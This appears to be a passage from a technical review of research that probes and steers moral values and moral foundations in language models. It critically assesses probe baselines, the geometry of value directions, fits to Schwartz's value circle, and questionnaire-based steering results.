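Testing a probe on held-out texts can show that it memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut the new texts share. One of Reblitz-Richardson's pairs contrasts a person who betrayed a woman with a person who greeted her, and a probe could classify it from the word "betrayed" alone. Reblitz-Richardson measured how well vocabulary alone could classify such pairs, using a classifier based only on which words a sentence contains, without word order or a language model. It was right 86% of the time.

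This helps explain the near-perfect scores at the first layer. The model has done little there to combine information from different words, so each activation mostly reflects the word at its own position. If a loyalty probe works equally well at the first layer and the tenth, the simplest explanation is that both probes detect words like "betrayed".

To reduce the influence of vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs in which the main action stays the same and a milder word changes. In one pair, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, someone gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. A classifier based on word counts was right on only 63% of these pairs. The pairs came in four kinds, depending on whether the motive, the recipient, the consequence or the roles made the difference. A probe trained on three kinds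 and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others, was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for the word-count classifier. During training, accuracy on these harder pairs rose later than accuracy on the easy ones, and it came to be highest in the middle layers.

The gap between 85% and 60% is good evidence that the activations carry more than word identity, but a word-count classifier is a weak baseline. It treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, whereas even a simple table of word vectors places such words close together. A probe that detected unpleasant words in general might transfer from motives to consequences without using the meaning of the whole sentence. This explanation fits the pairs about recipients less well, because there the kinder act involves the more unpleasant word. A stronger baseline would average the model's input vectors for the words,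 before any layer has processed them.

These probes also learn only one distinction, between the better and the worse version of an act. Their success is evidence that a model represents moral valence in context, but it doesn't show whether probes could read benevolence, loyalty and tradition separately under equally strict conditions.

*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (Karami, Zandi and Hatami, 2025) likewise found moral foundations easiest to decode in the middle layers, and activations from those layers also predicted how wrong people judged an act to be. Zhang and colleagues' value probes also did best around the middle in most of the models they tested. The pattern fits the idea that a model needs several layers to work out what a sentence means, but a peak in the middle does not by itself rule out that the probes rely on wording.

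Style can mislead a probe in another way. Reblitz-Richardson applied the six foundation probes, trained on plain statements, to short narratives about dilemmas. Overall accuracy was 61% in the small model and 54% in the larger one, and the authority and loyalty probes were close to chance. Yet the small model's directions scored the moral narrative higher than its neutral counterpart in more than 95% of cases.

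Both results can be true. Suppose loyal statements score 3 and neutral statements score 1, so the probe learns a cut-off of 2. If narrative style adds 4 to every score, loyal narratives score 7 and neutral ones 5. Loyal narratives still rank above neutral ones, but the probe labels both as loyal. A value score may therefore be reliable for comparing two versions of the same text but not for judging one text alone. Anyone using such scores to track a model's values across conversations would have to recalibrate them for each kind of conversation.

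### Five ethical theories and a failed check

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) probed for ethical theories instead of values. They used ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios in five groups: deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice (fairness) and commonsense morality. They turned each scenario into a question with two possible answers, A and B, and trained a separate probe for each framework on the activation at the end of the prompt. They tested six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

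The researchers then tested each probe on the other four frameworks. They reasoned that if a model had only one moral dimension, running from good to bad, a probe for any framework should do about equally well on all of them. But the probes' accuracy varied across frameworks. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, while a commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice, which is chance. In Mistral-7B and both Qwen models, virtue was isolated from the other frameworks. The researchers conclude that models do not reduce ethics to a single dimension.

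The inference is doubtful because the prompts for each framework also used different questions. The deontology question was whether something should occur, while the virtue question was whether a behaviour reflects a named trait. For a cruel act paired with the word "cruel", the correct answer to the virtue question is yes. A good-versus-bad probe would fail on such items even in a model with no other moral dimension. The poor transfer may therefore mean that each probe is specific to an ethical theory, or that it is specific to a form of question.

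The probes were also overconfident when Xu and colleagues applied them to other frameworks, with expected calibration errors above 0.4. This error is the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right, so a probe that is 95% confident and right 51% of the time has an error of 0.44. The overconfidence arises partly because a probe's confidence depends on how far an activation lies from the boundary, and an unfamiliar text can lie far from the boundary for reasons unrelated to ethics. A monitor built on such a probe could be most misleading in the unusual cases where someone would want to consult it.

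Xu and colleagues next asked whether disagreement between probes predicts unstable behaviour. Let *p*₁ be the probability from the deontology probe and *p*₂ the one from the utilitarian probe. They defined a conflict score

*C* = |*p*₁ − *p*₂| × min(*c*₁, *c*₂), where *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|

Each *c* measures a probe's confidence. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, and the conflict score is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If either probability is 0.5, the score is zero. The researchers selected scenarios with high and low scores, had each model answer each one ten times with a good deal of randomness, and measured how inconsistent the answers were. Conflict scores correlated with inconsistency at 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

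A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variance, and something other than a clash of ethical theories could explain it. A confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. Each scenario also belongs to only one framework, so at least one of the two probes was always applied outside its own framework, where probes had made confident mistakes in the transfer tests.

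After submitting the paper, the researchers reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning and found a low correlation between the probes' predictions before and after. Rewording should hardly affect a probe that detects a scenario's ethical content, so the researchers concluded that the probes depended partly on the benchmark's phrasing.

They also steered the models along the probe directions. This changed how often a model chose A over B but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate. One likely reason is that the probes read the activation just before the model had to produce a letter, so they may have detected which letter it was about to produce. Adding such a direction would favour one letter regardless of the scenario, which would not improve accuracy if that letter was correct about half the time.

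Xu and colleagues report these failures but still regard the transfer patterns as sound descriptions of how the models organise ethics. If the probes relied on phrasing, however, differences in phrasing between the five groups could also have produced the transfer patterns.

### What a convincing test needs

Paraphrasing is the most direct check because it changes the wording but keeps the value. A convincing probe should give a scenario nearly the same score after someone who has not seen the training texts rewords it.

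John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can achieve from word identity alone. For moral sentences, a researcher could divide the verbs into two groups at random, with "betrayed" and "thanked" in one and "greeted" and "robbed" in the other, then train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. The difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks is more informative than either alone, so 94% on the moral task is unimpressive if the probe reaches 90% on the random grouping.

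The third requirement is a test in a new domain, on texts by other authors, in another style and on other subjects, with the cut-off and layer fixed in advance. No study in the table meets all three requirements, and none reports a control task of this kind.

| Study | New kind of text | Check on wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Vignettes to Reddit posts: AUC from 0.55 | Compared length and sentiment of vignettes | Not reported |
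| Zhang and colleagues | Descriptions to events: matching probe scores higher | Texts about nine other values | Not reported |
| Reblitz-Richardson, six foundations | Statements to narratives: ranking holds, cut-off fails | Matched neutral sentences | Not reported |
| Reblitz-Richardson, harder pairs | Unseen kinds of contrast: 85% | Word counts: 60% | Not run |
| Xu and colleagues | Other ethical frameworks: 67% at one pairing, 51% at another | None before the paraphrase test | Low consistency |

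The evidence is stronger for a general moral signal that survives some changes of wording than for separate values. The tests on several values at once either found small differences, as with the Reddit posts, or used values and texts that a probe might distinguish by vocabulary.

Better probes would still not settle which list of values to use, because a probe finds a distinction that a researcher has already drawn. Probes can, to some degree, read moral foundations, ethical theories and a list of values that runs from patriotism to rest. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes that reached 100% on six unrelated concepts, including grammatical tense and the difference between singular and plural.

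Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the 7-billion-parameter model's activations for moral sentences by similarity, without using the labels. The groups hardly matched the six foundations, with an agreement of 0.03 at best on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A trained probe can find the foundations in this model, but they are not the main way its activations for moral sentences differ.

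## How the value directions are arranged

If a model has a direction for each of several values, those directions can be compared by the angles between them. The model would have a single axis from good to bad if the directions all coincided. If they were all at right angles, the position of benevolence could not be used to predict the position of power. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, which fits neither of these extremes.

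### A single moral direction

Early work on transformers looked for one axis. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They chose verbs that earlier research had ranked as good, bad or neutral, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal", and turned each into questions like "Should I lie?". They then applied principal component analysis to the model's vectors for these questions, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The first direction accounted for about 26% of the variance and ran from bad acts to good ones.

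Scores along this axis agreed well with people's opinions. The researchers asked 29 students and 234 online participants yes-or-no questions about what one should do, and the answers correlated with BERT's scores at 0.78 and 0.79. The scores also depended somewhat on context. "Killing people" scored −1.0, while "killing time" scored 0.4. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, although the online participants rated it 0.8, and "helping old people" scored only 0.1.

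The result depended partly on the choice of verbs. With verbs picked at random, the first component explained about 15% of the variance and correlated at best moderately with human ratings. Verbs chosen for being very good or very bad differ mainly in how good they are, so the analysis was likely to find a good-bad axis if BERT encoded one at all. The result is evidence that BERT represented moral approval roughly linearly, but not that approval was the only moral distinction it represented.

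*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) applied the same method in several languages and notes that the axis handled negation badly and scored every sentence, including morally neutral ones. It also calls a single axis "a simplistic model of morality". One axis would be especially limiting for Schwartz's values, because most people approve of both tradition and independent thought and disagree mainly about which matters more.

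### Six foundations with a common part

Reblitz-Richardson used probes to find a direction for each of six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. In the middle and later layers, the mean cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.26, and every pair had a positive cosine. The mean would be 1 if all six directions were the same and near 0 if they were unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations share a common moral component and that each also has a distinct component.

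Positive cosines can also come from the way researchers build the vectors. Suppose *a* and *b* are average activations for two unrelated concepts and *n* is the average for a set of neutral texts, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The difference vectors are *a* − *n* and *b* − *n*, and

cos(*a* − *n*, *b* − *n*) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The two concepts have nothing in common, but both vectors contain −*n*. If each concept had its own unrelated neutral texts, the cosine would be 0.

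Reblitz-Richardson measured this effect with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. When all six shared one set of 40 neutral statements, their mean cosine was 0.53. When each had its own matched neutral texts, as the moral foundations did, it was 0.013. A shared neutral set therefore can't explain the 0.26.

But 0.013 is an easy baseline to beat because it comes from unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic, whereas care, fairness and loyalty are all moral concerns. Six sports or six kinds of food might also share a component, even with carefully matched neutral texts. The comparison therefore shows only that moral foundations resemble one another more than six unrelated concepts do.

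The common component may not be moral either. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotional than their neutral counterparts, so the component might reflect emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and identifies the missing control as a set of contrasts that are emotional but not moral, such as a terrifying storm versus ordinary rain. Measuring the angles between the existing sentiment direction and the six moral ones would be a simple first check.

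The model learns the common component, whatever it is. The mean cosine between the foundations' directions was 0.06 before training, peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the directions slowly moved apart. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model had similar cosines, between 0.19 and 0.24 depending on the layer.

The study also reports that the six directions span "five effective dimensions" at every layer. Five is the maximum possible, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six vectors, and six points around their own average can span at most five dimensions, just as three points can span at most a plane. Six random directions also give five, as did the probes on the untrained model, so the number is not specific to morality. The result does rule out a single moral direction with slight variations, and Reblitz-Richardson claims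 no more than that.

Low cosines are also weaker evidence of separate values than they seem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means vectors for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 when they all came from the original sentences. Two vectors for the same foundation, one from those sentences and one from the separate vignettes, never had a cosine above 0.21. The "care" vector from the sentences was therefore more like the other foundations' vectors from the sentences than like the "care" vector from the vignettes. The vignette vectors are noisy, which lowers cosines. Even so, a cosine of 0.26 between care and fairness can't prove that the model separates them, because two vectors for care can have a lower cosine than that.

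### The verdict and the style of reasoning

A moral judgment has features besides its topic, such as whether it approves of the act and what kind of reason it gives. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for separate directions for these two features in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each scenario came with a question that appealed either to a rule ("Given the social rule that…") or to consequences ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved…"). The act was acceptable in half of each group and unacceptable in the rest.

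One probe learned a direction that separates the two styles of question, and another learned a direction that tracks the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores on the first direction correlated at 0.90 with the style of the question and at 0.03 with the verdict. Scores on the second correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and at 0.02 with the style. The two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.03. Results for Llama and Mistral were similar.

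Shi describes the directions as orthogonal, but 0.03 is the correlation between scores, not the cosine of the angle between the directions. The correlation depends on the texts as well as the vectors. If every question about rules had concerned an acceptable act, the scores would have been strongly correlated whatever the angle. Here all four combinations of the two labels were equally common, and that alone keeps the correlation low. Given how well each direction tracked its own label, the correlation had to fall between about −0.18 and 0.27.

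The first direction may also track wording more than reasoning. On 32 newly written questions, the style probe was right 19 times, where guessing would average 16. A simple search for hand-picked keywords was right 24 times. In one group of scenarios, both kinds of question began with the same words, and a probe trained on the other groups was right only 52% of the time.

The two directions are also not independent in their effects. When Shi steered Qwen along the style direction towards consequences, the model became more likely to call acts acceptable in all four groups, even though that direction supposedly carried no information about the verdict. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model can separate its verdict from the way a question is put, which goes beyond BERT's single axis. But it gives little support to a second dimension of value, such as a preference for rules over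 outcomes.

### How a common axis can hide a circle

Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions all had positive cosines with one another, while Schwartz's circle requires opposite values to have negative ones. Both can be true of the same model if the directions share a large common component and form a circle once that component is removed. Similarly, the ribs of a nearly closed umbrella all point mostly along the shaft but form a circle when viewed from the tip.

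Suppose the vector for each value *i* is

*v*ᵢ = *m* + *c*ᵢ

where *m* is common to all the values, and *c*ᵢ has length 1 and points at angle θᵢ around a circle at right angles to *m*. If *m* has length *M*, the cosine between two values is

cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) = (*M*² + cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)) / (*M*² + 1)

With *M*² = 2, values 18 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.98, and even values on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of 0.33. Subtracting the average of all the vectors removes *m* and leaves only the circle, so the two cosines become 0.95 and −1.

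Centring is often sensible, because the part that all the value vectors share may have nothing to do with values. In the largest search for Schwartz's circle, people wrote most of the answers that expressed a value, while a language model wrote the neutral answers. Each value vector therefore probably contained some of the difference between human and machine prose. Centring removes whatever part of that difference is the same for every value.

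Centring also changes what a negative cosine means. Before centring, the opposite values in the example had a cosine of 0.33, so steering towards one would also have moved the model somewhat towards the other. After centring, they look like perfect opposites. A negative cosine between centred vectors means that two values are less alike than the average pair, but not necessarily that the model treats them as conflicting. Centring questionnaire answers creates a similar problem.

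### Looking for Schwartz's circle

Abootorabi and colleagues ran this search on Schwartz's 19 refined values and a twentieth value, objectivity. For each value, they sampled 200 examples, each with a question, an answer that expressed the value and a neutral answer. They then computed a vector for each value at the layer that best separated the two kinds of answer.

With 20 values equally spaced on a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of any two values is therefore

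*T*ᵢⱼ = cos(18° × number of steps between *i* and *j*)

where the steps go the shorter way round. Neighbours such as achievement and dominance should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart a similarity of 0, and values ten steps apart a similarity of −1. The researchers centred the 20 vectors, computed the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs, and measured the rank correlation between the two lists. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs fell in exactly the order the theory predicts, from most to least similar.

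The researchers compared seven ways of making the vectors. Four start from the activations for texts that do and do not express the value. Of these, one is the difference-in-means vector, and another computes the same difference among sparse autoencoder features. SphericalSteer rotates an activation towards the difference-in-means direction instead of adding a vector to it, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, look for a change that makes the model more likely to give the desired answer. For methods that do not simply add a vector, they took the vector to be the average change that steering produced in the activations.

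| Source of the value vectors | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| OPT (optimised) | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| BiPO (optimised) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
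| COLD-Steer (optimised) | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The best correlation, 0.51, is well above what a random arrangement would usually produce, but squaring it suggests that the predicted order accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how the pairs rank. The reported probability of such a result by chance, less than one in ten trillion, is too low because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent. They come from only 20 vectors, and moving one vector changes 19 pairs. A better test would shuffle the value labels many times and count how often a shuffled order matched the theory at least as well as the real one.

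The target is uncertain. Abootorabi and colleagues put universalism next to self-direction, as Schwartz's earlier version of the theory did, but in people's answers benevolence is next to self-direction. People's values also don't form an evenly spaced circle. For both reasons, a model that reproduced the human pattern exactly would score below 1 on this test.

### Model size and instruction tuning

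Within each model family, larger models fitted the circle better. With difference-in-means vectors, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, 0.41 and then 0.46 as the Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.13 at 1 billion parameters to 0.41 at 12 billion. The trend did not hold across families, since Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, below the 0.41 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

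Small differences between models deserve little weight. Abootorabi and colleagues report two figures for the same method on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.37 in their comparison of models and 0.50 in their comparison of methods. That gap is larger than the difference between any two consecutive models in the Qwen3.5 series.

The growth with size could mean that larger models have a more human-like structure of values, or that they represent the meaning of any text more accurately. If texts about neighbouring values are similar, a model that represents their meaning more accurately will show the circle more clearly, whether or not its own choices follow that structure.

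Instruction tuning weakened the circle for all four methods that start from activations, by about half for the difference-in-means vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions damages the structure it learned from text. But they compared only one pair of models, and Yu and colleagues found that tuning strengthened the moral foundations in some models and weakened them in others.

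### Similar steering without the circle

The three optimised methods barely reproduced the circle, yet in Qwen3.5-9B they steered the model nearly as well as the others. In the test, the model chose between two answers, and the score was how often it chose the one that expressed the value. OPT raised this share by 9.6 percentage points and BiPO by 8.9, compared with 11.7 for difference-in-means vectors and 10.0 for sparse autoencoder features. A direction can therefore change a model's answers about a value without having the predicted relation to the directions for other values.

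The reason is that each method finds its vector differently. A difference-in-means vector describes where the model puts texts about benevolence. An optimised vector only has to make the benevolent answer more likely, and in thousands of dimensions many vectors can do that. Some of them may work through features that have little to do with benevolence.

The methods differed more in Llama-3.1-8B, where the optimised vectors raised the share by 6 to 7.5 points and difference-in-means vectors raised it by 17.6. ODESteer, one of the methods that start from activations, raised it by only 6.6 points but still recovered some of the circle. How well a method steers is therefore at least partly separate from how well it fits the theory.

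### Effects on neighbouring and opposite values

If the circle reflects something about how values work in the model, steering towards one value should affect the others in a predictable order. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured how the model's choices changed on questions about the other 19. This gave 380 results for each method.

Some vectors strongly affect every value, and some values are easy to increase with any vector. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each value. They then multiplied what remained by the predicted similarity, cos(18° × steps), and averaged the products to get a score. A high score means steering increases neighbouring values more, and opposite values less, than expected from these averages.

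The activation-based methods showed this pattern, while the optimised ones scored near zero. A second measure grouped the pairs by their distance on the circle and tested whether the average effect declined with each extra step. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect decline, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 in Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.99 in Llama. The optimised methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama.

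Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering towards a value suppresses opposing ones, but the adjusted figures cannot establish this. Suppose steering towards power raises achievement by 10 points and universalism by 2, when the averages would predict a rise of 6 for each. Subtracting the predicted rise gives +4 for achievement and −4 for universalism, even though the model has become more universalist. The unadjusted changes in the opposing values would have to be negative to show suppression.

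The transfer test also depends partly on the geometry. If the vectors for benevolence and universalism have a cosine of 0.8, adding 1 unit of one moves the activation 0.8 units along the other. So if the vectors steer at all, some transfer to similar values follows from the angles between them. Across the seven methods and two models, the transfer score had a correlation of 0.84 with fit to the circle and 0.78 with the method's success on the target value. With only 14 data points, this difference is too small to matter.

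One value can also influence another without lying close to it. A 2025 study by Yipeng Kang and others used sparse autoencoder features and questionnaire answers from models playing assigned roles to infer which values affect which. According to Abootorabi and colleagues, the resulting causal graphs differed from a human reference graph, but steering that took the models' graphs into account had fewer side effects. For someone who wants to adjust a model, the model's own pattern of influence may be more useful than Schwartz's.

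### Ten values in two components

The circle is two-dimensional, so if a model's value vectors followed it closely, they would lie mostly in one plane. Han and colleagues tested this with ten Schwartz values. For each value, they took the direction shared by the model's spontaneous and instructed expression of it, then applied principal component analysis to the ten directions. At one middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two components accounted for 72.5% of the variance. Ten unrelated directions would spread their variance almost evenly over nine components, so any two would account for about 22%.

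This is the strongest sign so far that a handful of dimensions might summarise value directions. Reblitz-Richardson's six foundations, by contrast, spread over all five available dimensions, but Han and colleagues drew on far more text. Noise from small samples points in every direction, which makes a set of vectors look higher-dimensional than it is.

A plane need not contain the right circle. Han and colleagues rotated and rescaled the ten points to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, then measured the fit on a scale where 1 is perfect. They did the same for random directions and for the real directions with the value labels shuffled:

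| Model | Value directions | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

In all three models, the real order of the values fitted the circle better than shuffled orders did, so the arrangement is not arbitrary. But in two of the three, the value directions fitted the circle barely better than random directions, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

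Han and colleagues also tested the four broad groups, such as conservation and openness to change, and called the fit of 0.6 to 0.7 strong. Random directions reached 0.53 to 0.56 on the same test, because four points are easy to rotate into place. The two components that hold most of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore differ from Schwartz's two axes. They could, for instance, separate values by the situations where users raise them.

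### Individualizing and binding foundations

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) form one group and the binding foundations form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this split at any layer, while Abootorabi and colleagues found a small split in both models they tested.

Reblitz-Richardson added liberty to the individualizing group and compared cosines within and between the groups. To estimate chance, Reblitz-Richardson considered all ten ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. With only ten divisions, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, so the test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The theory's division never ranked above fourth, and the most persistent pairing, care with sanctity, joined foundations that the theory puts in different groups.

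At the layer for which Reblitz-Richardson displays all the cosines, the mean cosine was 0.265 between foundations in the same group and 0.260 between foundations in different groups. Without liberty, the gap widens, with means of 0.28 and 0.24. Liberty's nearest neighbours at this layer were loyalty and authority, perhaps because sentences about oppression and sentences about disobedience both involve people in power. Dropping a foundation after seeing the results can't establish that the grouping is right, but it shows how easily the answer can change with which foundations are included.

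Abootorabi and colleagues used the revised list of six foundations, which omits liberty, and put care and equality in one group and the other four in another. With difference-in-means vectors, cosine similarities were about 0.10 higher within the groups than between them, but optimised vectors showed little or no difference. Six foundations can be divided into groups of two and four in only 15 ways, so this division would show the largest difference by chance one time in 15. Six of the seven within-group pairs come from the group of four, so the result mostly reflects how similar those four foundations are to one another.

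The two studies also used different models and texts. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences came from Claude, while Abootorabi and colleagues started from Reddit posts whose moral foundation at least three annotators had agreed on. Neither result is firm enough to contradict the other. People in most of the nations Atari and colleagues surveyed do not show the split into two groups either, so a model without it may resemble most people more closely than a model with it.

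### How labelled texts could produce a circle

A circle among value vectors might come from the examples rather than the model. Abootorabi and colleagues took about 97% of their examples from a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. An argument could have several labels, and each label produced a separate example. This gave 25,517 examples, an average of at least 2.7 values per argument.

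This overlap pulls vectors together. Suppose a model represents benevolence and universalism by directions *b* and *u* at right angles, each of length 1. Half of the arguments for each value express that value alone, and the other half express both. The average vectors are then

benevolence: *b* + ½*u*

universalism: ½*b* + *u*

and their cosine similarity is 0.8, although the underlying directions have nothing in common. If annotators often attach neighbouring values to the same argument, and rarely attach opposite ones, the vectors will form something like a circle whatever the model does.

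Abootorabi and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by preferring arguments with a single label. The correlation with the theory fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.46 to 0.32 for difference-in-means vectors. In Llama, the correlation for difference-in-means vectors fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. The correlations for plain activations also fell, which suggests that changing the examples had some general effect. About half of the new examples still had several labels, so the test reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. Since some correlation remained, overlap is unlikely to explain all of the correlation with the theory, but it could explain a good deal of it.

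Shared subject matter is harder to rule out. When the researchers paraphrased all the questions and answers, the correlation for difference-in-means vectors stayed at 0.46, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on particular words. But a paraphrased argument for protecting nature is still about forests or emissions. If arguments about security and conformity both tend to concern laws and policing, their vectors will be similar even in a model that only sorts texts by topic.

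An ordinary text-embedding model, which turns passages into vectors, would be a useful baseline. Researchers could take its average vector for answers that express each value, subtract its average vector for neutral answers, and compare the results with the circle. The plain activations in the table are not an equivalent baseline, because they have no neutral average subtracted.

An even simpler check, which needs no model, would be to count how often annotators gave each pair of values to the same argument and correlate those counts with the predicted similarities. A strong correlation would mean that people see compatible values in the same arguments. But if the counts matched the circle as well as the vectors do, the vectors would add little evidence that the model has a value circle of its own.

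## Changing behaviour by adding a value direction

A probe can detect a value in a model even if the model doesn't use it. Steering tests more directly whether the model does, and four groups have shifted models' answers by adding vectors for moral foundations, Schwartz's values or similar lists. It is less clear whether these shifts amount to a change of values.

### How a steering test works

The researcher has to choose a layer, the tokens at which to add the vector, and a strength. The same strength can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another, because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Yu and colleagues therefore measure strength relative to the usual length of an activation:

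ρ = α / average length of activations at that layer

They estimated the average from 10,000 web documents and tried seven values of the strength ρ between −0.20 and 0.20. At ρ = 0.20, the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Negative values push the model away from the foundation.

Researchers also have to choose carefully which outcome to measure. The easiest is the probability that the model gives each answer on a questionnaire. Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20, for an expected rating of 3.5. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, the expected rating rises to 3.85, but the most likely answer is still 4. Free-text replies are closer to ordinary use, but they need grading, usually by another language model.

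| Study | Where the vector goes | Strength | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | One layer, last token of the prompt | Up to a fifth of the usual activation length | Probabilities of questionnaire answers |
| Han and colleagues | One layer, every token | The highest with only a mild loss of general ability | Questionnaire answers, free text, dilemmas |
| Jin and colleagues | Most layers, every token | The smallest that satisfies a probe | Free-text answers to open questions |
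| Zhang and colleagues | One layer, a range of tokens | A range of strengths | Judgments of relevance, choices between two actions |

### Straight lines on a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along their vectors for the five moral foundations and scored each model on the revised moral foundations questionnaire. For each pair of model and foundation, they looked for layers where the seven scores rose almost linearly with steering strength (an R² of at least 0.90), then reported the layer where steering had the strongest effect. At least one layer qualified in 68 of the 70 pairs.

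That count is weaker evidence than it sounds. If *S* is the questionnaire score, then for small α

*S*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *S*(*h*) + α × (slope of *S* along *v*)

Any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough range, so a random vector might also produce a straight line. That line would rise at about half of the layers, and these models have at least 28 layers to choose from. Yu and colleagues did not run the same procedure on random vectors, so it is unclear how many of the 70 pairs could qualify by chance.

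The size of the response varied widely across models and foundations. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B the slope was 1.42, so a push of ρ = 0.20 raised the score by about 0.28 on a five-point scale. In the base version the same push raised it by about 0.08. Tuning had an even larger effect on Mistral-7B, increasing the rise from 0.03 to 0.52, but it reduced the response of all four Qwen models by a factor of two to four. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, authority responded less than a fifth as strongly as care, although authority was the easiest foundation to read in the base models.

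Each of these scores covers only the foundation that matches the vector. Agreeing with an item always raises the score for its foundation, so a vector that made a model agree with everything would look successful as either a care vector or a loyalty vector.

Yu and colleagues guarded against this in a second experiment. They subtracted the average activation for authority scenarios from the average for care scenarios, steered the models along the difference, and gave them a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They centred the answers to remove any general tendency to agree. Moral psychology predicts that a push towards care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Including the two broader groups that contain these values, there were six predictions for each model. Of the 84 results, 76% had the predicted sign, compared with the 50% expected from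 guessing.

The 84 results are not independent, however, because one broader group's score is the average of the universalism and benevolence scores. A result also counts as correct if the change has the predicted sign, no matter how small it is. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B counts as a success for benevolence with a slope of 0.001, a change of 0.0002 points at the strongest push. Success depended heavily on the model. The three Qwen2.5 base models matched every prediction, and the Mistral base model matched none.

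The same push was also supposed to shift models' self-descriptions towards "liberal". It did so in four of the 14 models, left four unchanged and moved six slightly towards "conservative". Yu and colleagues attribute the weak result to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from taking political positions. Such training could explain the four unchanged models, which were all instruction-tuned, but four of the six that moved towards "conservative" were base models. The paper's main text still lists political ideology among the traits that steering "reliably" changes.

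For each foundation, Yu and colleagues added together the ten sparse autoencoder features whose directions were most similar to its vector. This combination moved the questionnaire score more than the full vector did in 17 of 20 tests on four models. Some of the features are only loosely related to the foundation. Those matched to authority in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B include one for polite, expert-style explanations and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". If features like these helped raise the authority score, the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model became more deferential.

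### Spontaneous and instructed values

Han and colleagues found larger effects with the ten Schwartz values. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a vector derived from the model's spontaneous answers raised the questionnaire score for the matching value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. Vectors derived from answers the model gave when told to hold the value raised it by 2.44 points.

They chose the layer and strength using the same questionnaire, which inflates these figures. They also allowed a drop of up to five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When the model answered the questionnaire in its own words and GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 10, the gains were 1.03 and 1.12. The instructed vectors moved the score by about half the available range when the model picked an answer, and by about a ninth when it wrote one.

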